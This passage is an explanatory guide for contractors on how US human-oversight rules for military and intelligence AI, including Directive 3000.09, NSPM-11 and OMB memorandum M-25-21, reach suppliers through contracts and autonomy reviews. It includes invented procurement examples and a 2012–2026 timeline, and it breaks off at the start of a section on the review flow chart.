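# Human oversight requirements for AI in US defence and intelligence contracts, and how contractors meet them

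## How an oversight rule becomes a contractor's duty

Human oversight requirements are the rules and contract terms that keep people in charge of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do for the US armed forces and intelligence agencies. Human oversight covers any arrangement under which an identified person can understand, direct, stop and answer for what a system does. Private companies build many of these systems, so a commander's control may depend on a display, a stop function or a log that a supplier has to design.

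Human oversight became a larger subject in January 2026, when the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) set out an "AI-first" agenda. The law firm Holland & Knight lists the agenda's projects in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. They include giving about three million civilian and military staff access to the most advanced generative models, and working on AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to execution.

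Most of the oversight rules are directed at the government and give suppliers no instructions. A supplier's legal duty usually comes later, through its contract.

### The instruments and whom they bind

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Example, with its status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature | Whomever the text names: sometimes companies, more often an agency head | Fiscal 2026 defence act: in force |
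| Executive order | The president | Executive agencies | Order of 2 June 2026 on AI innovation and security: in force |
| National security memorandum | The president | Defence, intelligence and other agencies with national security work | NSPM-11: in force, with several follow-on policies ordered |
| Budget office memorandum | The White House Office of Management and Budget | Agencies, mostly for ordinary federal systems | M-25-21 on agencies' use of AI: in force |
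| Department directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | The department's own military and civilian staff | Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons: 2023 text in force, update ordered in June 2026 |
| Acquisition regulation | The government's procurement regulators | Contracting officers, and companies through the clauses | Federal Acquisition Regulation and its defence supplement: in force |
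| Contract clause | The government and the company, by signing | The parties to that contract | "Any lawful use" wording: ordered in January 2026 for AI service contracts |

Congress can bind companies directly. The criminal law against breaking into computers, for example, applies to AI developers as it does to anyone else. In the executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing such laws against the misuse of AI, according to *Harden It or Ship It?* by the law firm Ward & Berry. The annual defence authorization acts, which set policy for the Defense Department, more often give orders to the Secretary of Defense. Under the fiscal 2026 act, the Secretary must notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, according to the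 Emerging Technology Observatory. This duty does not fall on the weapon's manufacturer, though officials may well ask it for the description. Other provisions of the act affect sellers more directly. These include physical and cybersecurity requirements for the procurement of AI systems, according to the Institute for Law & AI, which officials can hardly meet without placing some demands on the companies they buy from.

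Presidential orders and memoranda instruct officials in the executive branch. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the current policy on AI in defence and intelligence, is addressed to fifteen officials and no companies. Its closing section also rules out any right to enforce it against the government in court, so neither a supplier nor a person harmed by an AI system can sue under it. Budget office memoranda likewise instruct agencies, but they deal mainly with ordinary federal systems. Separate rules cover national security systems, which serve intelligence, military command and weapons.

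A department directive ranks below all of these. Holland & Knight's description of the January 2026 changes includes a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements that do not come from statute. An oversight rule that exists only in department policy is therefore easier to set aside than one that Congress has enacted, though it is unclear whether the board would ever waive the weapons directive.

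Acquisition regulations connect the government's internal rules to the seller. They require contracting officers to put certain clauses into certain contracts, and a company that signs accepts those clauses along with the price and delivery date.

### From policy to contract

Within the government, the program office and the contracting officer do most of the work of turning oversight rules into contract duties. The program office manages the purchase of a system and works out what the system must do. The contracting officer has authority to sign, change and end the contract. A company's obligations change when the contracting officer signs a modification, not when a program manager makes a request. In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress directed the department to replace the program executive officers above the program offices with portfolio acquisition executives, who manage groups of related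 programs.

The prime contractor holds the contract with the government. Its subcontractors have agreements only with the prime or with one another, so a government term normally applies to them when the prime copies it into the subcontract. Lawyers call this flow-down. A developer whose AI model is inside another firm's product may be such a subcontractor, two or three agreements away from the official who wanted the oversight.

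Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon's interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", as the Congressional Research Service explains in its *Defense Primer* (2026). This requirement binds the department, so a company that offers a confusing control screen for an armed drone may lose the sale, but it has broken no duty of its own. The program office can, however, write a requirement for the screen into the statement of work, the part of a contract that describes the job. It might require that a trained operator be able to see which target the drone has selected and call off the attack within a set number of seconds. The contracting officer then puts the requirement into the solicitation, the government's invitation to bid. Once the company signs the resulting contract, it owes the government a screen that works as described. Operators try the screen under realistic conditions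 in an acceptance test, and if it fails, the government can refuse delivery.

A policy can also reach a contractor through a standard contract clause, or through a review that the program must pass before going ahead. When there is a review, the directive still places the duty on officials, but they need evidence for it, and the contract will usually require the contractor to provide that evidence.

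The "any lawful use" wording followed the same route, but it broadens permitted use instead of limiting it. On 9 January 2026 the department's leadership ordered officials to include this wording, which lets the government use an AI product for any legal purpose, in any contract for AI services within 180 days. The order itself changed no contracts, so a company with an existing agreement had no new obligation until someone amended it.

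A requirement missing from a contract can still affect the contractor in two ways. Since *G. L. Christian and Associates v. United States* (1963), courts have read some missing clauses into contracts where a regulation made the clause mandatory and it expressed a significant part of procurement policy. A memorandum or directive alone does not meet that test. The contractor can also lose the contract. NSPM-11 provides for agencies to secure some of its aims "through contractual clauses or other means", but in it the president also told agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. Termination for default requires a failure to perform the contract, so the government would still need a term that the company had broken. Termination for convenience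 requires no fault, so a supplier can lose business over a policy that never appeared in its contract.

How policy will be written into contracts is still uncertain. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects officials to turn the memorandum's main policies into contract requirements. Ward & Berry expects these requirements to come through controls that defence suppliers already know, such as access restrictions, logging and change control, rather than through a new rulebook for AI. The firm also warns that until the follow-on guidance appears, some program offices will favour speed and others assurance. Two companies with similar products could then face quite different acceptance criteria.

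Other transaction agreements fall outside most procurement rules. The department uses them largely for research, prototypes and follow-on production. The standard clauses do not apply to these agreements automatically, and the two sides negotiate the terms. Whether a contractor has an oversight duty therefore depends heavily on whether the negotiators included one. Holland & Knight advises contractors to plan for greater reliance on these agreements and other flexible instruments.

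### Three meanings of human oversight

Even a clear duty to provide "human oversight" leaves a good deal open, because people use the phrase for at least three arrangements.

A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve each action before the system takes it. The Congressional Research Service applies the term to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Its examples include "fire and forget" missiles, which complete the attack by themselves after a person identifies the target. The human decision may therefore come well before the impact, and it may cover a group of targets.

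With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can intervene. This works only if the person has enough time to notice a mistake and a working link to stop it. A weapon with a human out of the loop selects and engages targets after activation with no further intervention. US policy does not prohibit such weapons.

Human accountability after the fact is a different safeguard, in which an identified commander or official answers for the result whether or not anyone could have intervened at the time. In NSPM-11 the president kept commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for lawful use. An organisation could meet that requirement even with a fully autonomous weapon, provided somebody ordered its use and the records show who.

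The central phrase of Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", does not specify which level a weapon needs. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment concerns the wider decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

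For the maker of the drone screen, these meanings lead to different products. If a person must approve each strike, the software must be unable to proceed without that approval, and the screen must show enough information for the person to make an informed decision. Supervision requires a live picture and a stop command that still works when the enemy jams the radio. Accountability requires records of who gave which order and which version of the software was running. If a solicitation mentions "human oversight" without further detail, a bidder cannot tell which of these to price and would do well to ask the contracting officer before bidding.

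### The decisions at stake

The demanding oversight rules apply to consequential decisions, meaning those with grave effects on people. The use of force ranks first, closely followed by target nomination, which is proposing a person or object for possible attack, and then by surveillance of individuals, detention, and decisions to grant or refuse security clearances and benefits. Software that schedules vehicle repairs, for example, does not need elaborate oversight.

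No single rule covers all defence and intelligence uses of AI. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, and it excludes unarmed platforms and cyberspace capabilities. It may therefore not cover a decision-support tool that sorts aerial footage and recommends targets to an analyst, even if the recommendation leads to a strike. This limit matters more as such tools spread. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the department approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026, opening the way to greater use of AI in designating targets. Decisions on clearances and benefits look more like civilian administration, and the budget office has a separate category, high-impact AI, for civilian-type uses that seriously affect people.

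### Timeline, 2012 to 2026

- 21 November 2012: The Defense Department issues the first Directive 3000.09, by the date that the Federation of American Scientists recorded.
- 25 January 2023: The department announces a reissue of the directive with its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).
- December 2023: The fiscal 2024 defence act becomes law and requires notice to Congress of changes to the directive.
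- October 2024: President Biden issues NSM-25 on AI in national security.
- December 2024: The fiscal 2025 defence act becomes law and requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.
- April 2025: The White House budget office issues M-25-21.
- 18 December 2025: President Trump signs the fiscal 2026 defence act, by the date in AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.
- 9 January 2026: The Defense Department orders "any lawful use" language into AI service contracts within 180 days.
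- First half of 2026: The department designates the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refuses such terms, and a federal court issues an injunction, by Fudan University's account.
- April 2026: The department approves a revised targeting doctrine, according to Bloomberg's report.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs the executive order on AI innovation and security.
- 5 June 2026: President Trump issues NSPM-11, which rescinds and replaces NSM-25.
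- 10 June 2026: Senators finish marking up a fiscal 2027 defence bill with language on human judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.
- 16 June 2026: The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) reports that bill.
- 8 July 2026: The 180-day period for the "any lawful use" language ends.
- 22 July 2026: The House of Representatives passes its fiscal 2027 defence bill.
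- 3 September 2026: The 90-day period for updating Directive 3000.09 ends, the early-September deadline in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.
- 3 September 2026: The 90-day period in NSPM-11 for issuing a policy on AI governance in national security systems ends.
- 3 October 2026: The 120-day period in NSPM-11 for submitting standard testing methods ends.
- 8 December 2026: The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee release the negotiated text of the fiscal 2027 defence bill.

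## Finding out which oversight rules apply to a contract

A solicitation for an AI product might not mention the oversight policies that the program office has to follow. A bidder can work out most of them by asking four questions about the product and its buyer. The questions follow from the scope of Directive 3000.09, NSPM-11 and the budget office's M-25-21, and are not an official test.

1. Is the system a weapon? If so, and if the buyer belongs to the Defense Department, Directive 3000.09 applies.
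2. Is it a national security system, or part of one? If so, M-25-21 does not apply, and the rules come from NSPM-11 and the policies that officials write under it.
3. Is the buyer an intelligence agency? If so, it is exempt from the minimum practices in M-25-21 even on its ordinary systems.
4. Does the output drive a decision about a person? On an ordinary system, a yes usually makes the use high-impact AI, and the agency must follow the minimum practices.

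A bidder needs to answer all four questions, because the answer to more than one can be yes. The guidance software in a missile, for example, is part of both a weapon and a national security system.

It can be hard to tell whether software is part of a weapon system. The Defense Department's dictionary of military terms defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services, personnel and means of delivery they need to be self-sufficient. Software that steers a missile clearly fits this definition, but targeting aids are harder to classify. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the department's definitions over replacing them.

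Agencies identify national security systems using a definition in federal information security law. A system qualifies if its use involves intelligence activities, codes and ciphers for national security, command of military forces, or equipment that is integral to a weapon. It also qualifies if the agency must protect it at all times as classified, or if it is critical to a military or intelligence mission and is not routine administrative software for work such as payroll, logistics or personnel management. A contractor's own computers can qualify if the contractor runs them on the agency's behalf. Civilian agencies also own or operate national security systems, according to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, so a contract with a civilian agency may involve one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for the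 government, publishes a checklist for deciding whether a system qualifies.

Several of the intelligence community's eighteen members, including the National Security Agency (NSA), are part of the Defense Department. The same government office can therefore be both a defence customer and an intelligence customer.

The question about people depends on how staff use the output. A program that ranks applications affects applicants far more if clerks reject everything at the bottom of the list than if they read every file. Two buyers can reach different answers about the same product, and one buyer's answer can change a year later. Officials make these determinations, so a bidder should ask the contracting officer for them in writing, and for a description of who will use the output and for what.

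### What NSPM-11 requires

President Trump's NSPM-11 has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must look for missions in which AI could help, remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models without delay. Under adaptation, they must draw on commercial and open-source products from large and small suppliers. They may customise products or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

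The safeguards are mostly in the other two pillars. The Assurance pillar requires all AI technologies the agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" by design and to operate within law, policy and guidance. Agencies must also test them. The pillar also includes the provision on suppliers' power to disable or alter a system, which relates to the disputes over usage limits.

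The memorandum's accountability paragraph prohibits agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. It also requires their use of AI to respect civil liberties and the privacy of American citizens. Commanders, directors and agency heads at every level of command are accountable for meeting "these obligations", which, read literally, are the ones in that paragraph. A commander's responsibility for an unlawful air strike comes from the law of war and military law, and the memorandum adds little to it.

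The phrase "human oversight" occurs once in the memorandum, where the president accuses competitors of having little regard for it. A contractor looking for a duty to keep a person in charge has to find it in the definitions, mainly those of controllability and steerability. Controllability is "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action as needed. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.

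A program that flags vehicles in aerial footage is steerable if the agency can get it to look for rocket launchers and ignore farm traffic. It is controllable if someone can notice that it has begun to flag ambulances and then correct it or switch it off. Neither definition specifies who must have this ability or how quickly they must act. An automatic monitor that shut the program down would arguably satisfy the wording with no person involved. The solicitation has to supply the missing details.

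The memorandum left much of the detail to later documents. The White House set deadlines of 90 and 120 days from 5 June 2026, and these are the tasks with some bearing on oversight:

| Task | Officials responsible | Due in 2026 | Bearing on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 | Secretary of Defense | 3 September | Rules for autonomy in weapons |
| Issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; budget office director | 3 September | Likely replacement for the rules under NSM-25 |
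| Issue a classified annex | Not specified | 3 September | Unknown to the public |
| Plan computing resources, including an AI test range | President's science adviser; budget office director | 3 September | A place to test controls |
| Revise procurement to bring in advanced models quickly | Secretary of Defense; Director of National Intelligence; heads of agencies with intelligence elements | 3 October | Less time for review before purchase |
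| Create an AI curriculum for staff | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of Defense | 3 October | Operators' knowledge of AI's limits |
| Write a joint strategy for risk management and assurance | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of Defense; NSA director | 3 October, for review | Baseline security practices |
| Submit standard testing methods | Secretary of Defense, through the NSA director; Director of National Intelligence | 3 October, for review | Evidence that controls work |

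Other tasks with the October deadline cover security partnerships with companies, shared data and models, and a reserve of outside AI experts.

The governance policy matters most to contractors because it should replace the general rules that NSPM-11 removed. The people responsible for writing it had to be organised first. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump re-established the Committee on National Security Systems and made the NSA director national manager for those systems.

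Both deadlines have passed. As of early December 2026, there is no known public text of the governance policy or of an updated Directive 3000.09. Officials may have missed the dates, or they may have issued one or both documents in restricted form. The October date for the joint strategy and the testing methods was only for submitting them to White House officials, who review them before any publication.

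Until the new policy is published, M-25-21 is the best public guide to what it will contain. The president instructed the new policy's drafters to "maximize consistency" with the rules for ordinary systems, to the extent appropriate, and to include reporting requirements. Once the policy is published, each agency must revise its own policies to match and review them every year, so the rules will probably change during a five-year contract.

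For now, the footnotes to M-25-21 contain a short list of existing rules for national security systems, including the Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI, the intelligence community's principles of AI ethics and Directive 3000.09. All three are older than NSM-25, so its rescission did not obviously affect them. A bidder should ask whether the program office still applies the department's strategy after the changes of January 2026.

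### The framework that NSPM-11 rescinded

President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25) in October 2024, as Executive Order 14110, his general order on AI from October 2023, had instructed. The memorandum's three objectives were to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to build international rules for AI. It also made the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, the main point of contact for developers who volunteered their models for safety testing.

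The working rules were in a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. It barred agencies from using AI for some purposes, including tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and making the final decision on a person's immigration status. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. A person also had to stay in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

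A second group of uses counted as high-impact, including identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. An agency had to assess the risks of these uses, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators, monitor the results and make particular people accountable for decisions. The agency's chief AI officer could waive some of these practices. The agency also had to keep a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses.

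| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework (rescinded) | NSPM-11 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | A detailed list | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | A separate category with stricter rules | No such category |
| Inventory | Yearly, for high-impact uses | None in the memorandum; reporting left to the governance policy |
| Human oversight | A minimum practice for high-impact uses | Controllability for all AI; accountability of commanders and agency heads |
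| Testing | A minimum practice for high-impact uses | Required for AI generally, with standard methods to follow |

The president rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" without naming the framework, but the phrase has no other obvious meaning. The nuclear principle has some independent support because Congress endorsed it as a statement of policy in the fiscal 2025 defence act.

### Whether the safeguards were lost or moved

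Some critics think the country has simply lost protections. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's assurances on constitutional rights, civil liberties and privacy as lip service. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because such surveillance was already unlawful. Several of the framework's prohibitions also restated existing law, but others went further, such as its limits on inferring people's emotions.

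The assurance pillar also deals with a different problem from the old list, because a system can be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable and still be used for an unacceptable purpose. For example, an agency could use a face-recognition network that meets all four criteria to follow people to a political meeting. Under the framework, an official could point to a specific line that ruled this out, but under NSPM-11 the official has to argue that the surveillance is unlawful or unauthorized.

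Supporters of NSPM-11 describe the older memorandum, NSM-25, as an obstacle. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 blames NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" and for dependence on single vendors. It presents accountability through the chain of command as central to the new policy. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also welcomed the change. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* praises the call for updated military AI policies and more technical talent.

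One could reasonably argue that the safeguards now apply more directly to the AI products themselves. The assurance requirements cover every AI technology that an agency adopts, while most of the framework's practices covered only the high-impact group. If program offices write the requirements into contracts, as Crowell & Moring expects, the government can reject a product that fails to meet them. The framework gave suppliers much less reason to build a good stop function, because officials could waive it and no outsider could enforce it in court. One contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that the purchases and requirements of the next three years will determine which companies operate at scale, and on whose terms, which would mean that governance takes effect through procurement.

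A contract can require a company to supply a stop button, but it cannot make an officer press it. It also cannot easily forbid the government from using a product for a lawful purpose that the old framework excluded, particularly now that the Defense Department wants "any lawful use" terms. Assurance and contracts can replace the framework's rules on testing and, in part, on training and monitoring, but they are a poor substitute for its limits on purpose or its inventories. The governance policy could restore some of these by borrowing from M-25-21. Its text has not been published, so the claim that the safeguards have moved is still mostly a prediction.

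### Ordinary systems and high-impact AI

M-25-21 applies when a defence or civilian agency uses AI outside national security systems. The budget office gave it the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, M-24-10, but kept much of its substance. According to Brookings' *New OMB Memos Signal Continuity in Federal AI Policy*, the budget office merged the older "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one and retained the testing, impact assessments, monitoring and waivers.

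AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health and safety, access to government services, and critical infrastructure. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on federal benefits and employment, biometric identification in public places, and much police work. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

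Vought states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a human signature does not take a system out of the category. It is harder to settle whether the system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. If caseworkers follow software's recommendations to refuse claims 98 times in 100, the agency could still call the output one factor among several, but its own records would be evidence against that.

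For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Testing before deployment. The tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes. An agency without access to the supplier's code or model must test in another way, for example by querying the service or by giving the supplier test data and collecting the results.
2. An AI impact assessment. This sets out the purpose, expected benefit, data, costs, effects on privacy and civil rights, and schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.
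3. Continuing monitoring. Staff must look for declining performance, security problems and changes in how people use the system, with periodic human review where feasible.
4. Training for operators. It must be specific to the product and teach them to interpret its output and act on it.
5. Human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". Where practicable, the system also needs a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
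6. Remedies. People affected by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Feedback. End users and the public must have a way to comment on the use, where appropriate.

The fifth practice lets the agency choose between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. The memorandum gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. Waiting for a person to approve each action would defeat its purpose, but the agency must still decide who oversees the mechanism and is accountable for it. On most other systems, the fail-safe might be a rule that sends doubtful cases to staff or a switch that returns the whole process to manual work.

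Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document these practices. An agency must now stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. To comply, the agency will need the supplier's help with at least the testing, the data summary and the training. If a supplier refuses to disclose anything about its data, the agency may be unable to approve the product.

Small, time-limited pilots are exempt from the required practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. The same officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must renew the finding each year and must report the waiver to the budget office within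 30 days. The agency publishes a summary, as far as the law allows. A contractor should ask for a copy of any waiver, since it may remove work from the contract that will be required again when the waiver ends.

Agencies also list their uses of AI every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them to report each high-impact use individually. The Defense Department does not have to list individual uses, but it must follow the minimum practices on ordinary systems. Intelligence agencies are exempt from both duties, though OMB encourages them to adopt the practices.

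### What the executive orders add

Recent executive orders on AI add little to a contractor's oversight duties. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but NSM-25, which was based on it, stayed in force for another sixteen months.

On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on American leadership in AI. It affected oversight indirectly, by requiring the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to revise M-24-10, as Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025) explains. OMB then issued M-25-21. A bidder who has read that memorandum will learn little more from the order.

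Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, does not set a standard of human control for military or intelligence systems. Its instruction on prosecuting misuse could still matter to a company if someone uses the company's product in a crime.

The order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but does not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). A solicitation for a "Super Intelligence" tool may therefore concern quite simple software, and the same four questions still apply.

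### Four invented contracts

An Army program office wants to buy a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until a target appears and then dives into it. Because this is a weapon, the bidder starts with the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The munition's computers are integral to a weapon, so they are part of a national security system. M-25-21 therefore does not apply, but NSPM-11's assurance requirements do. The bidder then has to establish whether the operator or the munition selects the target. If the operator marks one vehicle and the munition only follows it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the munition to an area and it selects a vehicle by itself, the weapon is autonomous and may need senior review. A software update could make a semi-autonomous munition autonomous, so the contractor should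 repeat this check before changing how the munition selects targets.

An Air Force office wants software that combines drone video with intercepted radio signals and proposes people and vehicles to attack. An officer accepts or rejects each proposal. The software is part of a national security system, but whether it counts as a weapon is debatable. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for treating the whole "kill chain" as a weapon system, including the software that selects targets. It calls for a new definition that would do this, which suggests that the current one does not clearly cover the whole chain.

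If officials decide that the software is not a weapon, Directive 3000.09 does not apply. Neither does M-25-21, even though the software contributes to a very serious decision about a person. NSPM-11, the department's own AI policies and the general law on targeting still apply. The bidder should get the decision on weapon status in writing and ask what the officer must see before accepting a proposal. The weapon status could change if the office later connects the software directly to a launcher.

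Suppose the NSA wants a program that reads intercepted messages and puts the most important at the top of an analyst's queue. The program is not a weapon. It is a national security system and its buyer is an intelligence agency, and either fact would exempt it from M-25-21's minimum practices. It may still affect people, because an analyst could open an investigation because of a highly ranked message, or never see a message that would have cleared somebody. The rules come from surveillance law, the intelligence community's ethics principles and NSPM-11's accountability terms. Controllability would mean, at a minimum, that a supervisor can inspect the low-ranked messages and correct the ranking. If the same company sold the program to a civilian office for sorting letters from the public, that office would have to follow M-25-21, but probably would not need the minimum practices.

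A Defense Department benefits office wants software to screen claims from the families of dead service members and flag possible fraud. The software would do routine administrative work on an ordinary network, so it is neither a weapon nor a national security system, and the office is not part of the intelligence community. Fraud detection in government services is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so all seven minimum practices apply, alongside NSPM-11's general policies, which cover the whole department. The published rules for human review are therefore much more detailed for this software than for the software that proposes people for attack.

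The supplier can build most of the practices into the software. It can test the software on old claims whose correct outcome the office already knows, and show caseworkers the reason for each flag. If a data feed fails, the fail-safe should send new claims to staff instead of rejecting them. A widow whose claim is refused needs a way to reach a person who can reopen the file and overrule the software. If the office wants to go live before the appeal process is ready, its managers cannot waive the requirement themselves and have to take the case to the chief AI officer.

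## Taking a weapon system through the Pentagon's autonomy review

A contractor taking a weapon through the Pentagon's autonomy review in December 2026 still has to work from the January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09. The deadline for updating it passed on 3 September, but no new version has appeared publicly. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the 2023 review as current practice. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an official memo of 30 November that set deadlines for creating the command, but does not mention a new directive. A restricted version may exist, so a bidder should ask the contracting officer which text applies.

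The new command may itself require an amendment to the 2023 text. Under that text, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies develop weapons and submit them for review, while the other combatant commands appear mainly as users. Vincent reports that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wants the Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like authorities", and that its planners intend to discuss acquisition powers with Congress by the end of December. If the command starts buying its own weapons, someone will have to decide who submits them for review.

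The rules may also change during a program. The 2023 directive could have stood for up to ten years, according to Human Rights Watch, but in NSPM-11 the president ordered annual reviews of it. A weapon that takes four years to develop could have its first review under one version of the directive and its second under another.

### What the directive covers

The directive covers the design, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, both lethal and non-lethal, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It applies even to weapons that contain no AI, as a department official pointed out in Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Tan notes that the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and attack radar transmitters in the early 1990s, was arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition.

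The Department of Defense excluded cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance and unguided munitions from its autonomy review. It also excluded munitions that an operator steers manually, for example by wire or laser, and any system that is not a weapon system.

A product can lose its exclusion from the directive when someone modifies it. A surveillance drone, for example, is excluded until the Army arms it. Critics used to complain that early armed drones had escaped review because the first models carried no weapons. Human Rights Watch thinks the 2023 rules on modified systems may partly address that complaint. It also notes that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively.

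### The three categories

The directive's categories depend on what the operator does, not on how sophisticated the machine is. The hypothetical loitering munition from the previous section could fall into any of them without a change to its airframe, camera or warhead.

| Category | The operator's part | The munition in this category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual targets or specific target groups | The operator marks one vehicle on a screen, and the munition follows and strikes it | No, if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
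| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs | The munition selects a vehicle and strikes unless the operator cancels | Yes, outside the exempt classes |
| Autonomous without supervision | Activates the weapon and need do nothing more | The munition selects and strikes a vehicle with its radio off | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

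Operator-supervised weapons are formally a type of autonomous weapon. A stop button therefore does not make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous.

Whether a munition counts as autonomous can depend on the term "specific target group". The Department of Defense defines this as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. An operator who tells the munition to attack any rocket launcher of a certain model has not selected a target in this sense. The munition is autonomous because it makes the selection itself.

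Tan asks how tightly the operator must define the group. In Tan's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The 2023 text does not settle whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, or who would be responsible if they struck the wrong ones. A cautious contractor would design the drones to need the operator's approval again once the formation breaks up.

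Missiles that find their target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if the tactics for using them maximise the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, has only targets the operator selected in its field of view. The contractor has to supply the figures behind those tactics. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres during a three-minute flight, so a slower missile or a wider field of view could bring in vehicles that nobody selected.

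A semi-autonomous weapon may still track targets, rank them and steer through the final dive by itself. According to Tan, operators chose the final target groups in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal. Outsiders often cannot tell from the hardware whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or fully autonomous. After a United Nations report on the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, some analysts called the drone fully autonomous, which its manufacturer disputed.

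Some products can operate more autonomously than their users allow. Anduril, a US defence company, marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator made the final decision on each attack. Tan concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous one.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously. A supplier therefore takes some risk by delivering software with a dormant autonomous mode, because officials have to decide what the department intends to do with it. The supplier can avoid this question by removing the mode, or at least locking it so that a unit in the field cannot turn it on.

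### The flow chart and the exempt classes

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. A weapon skips the review if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

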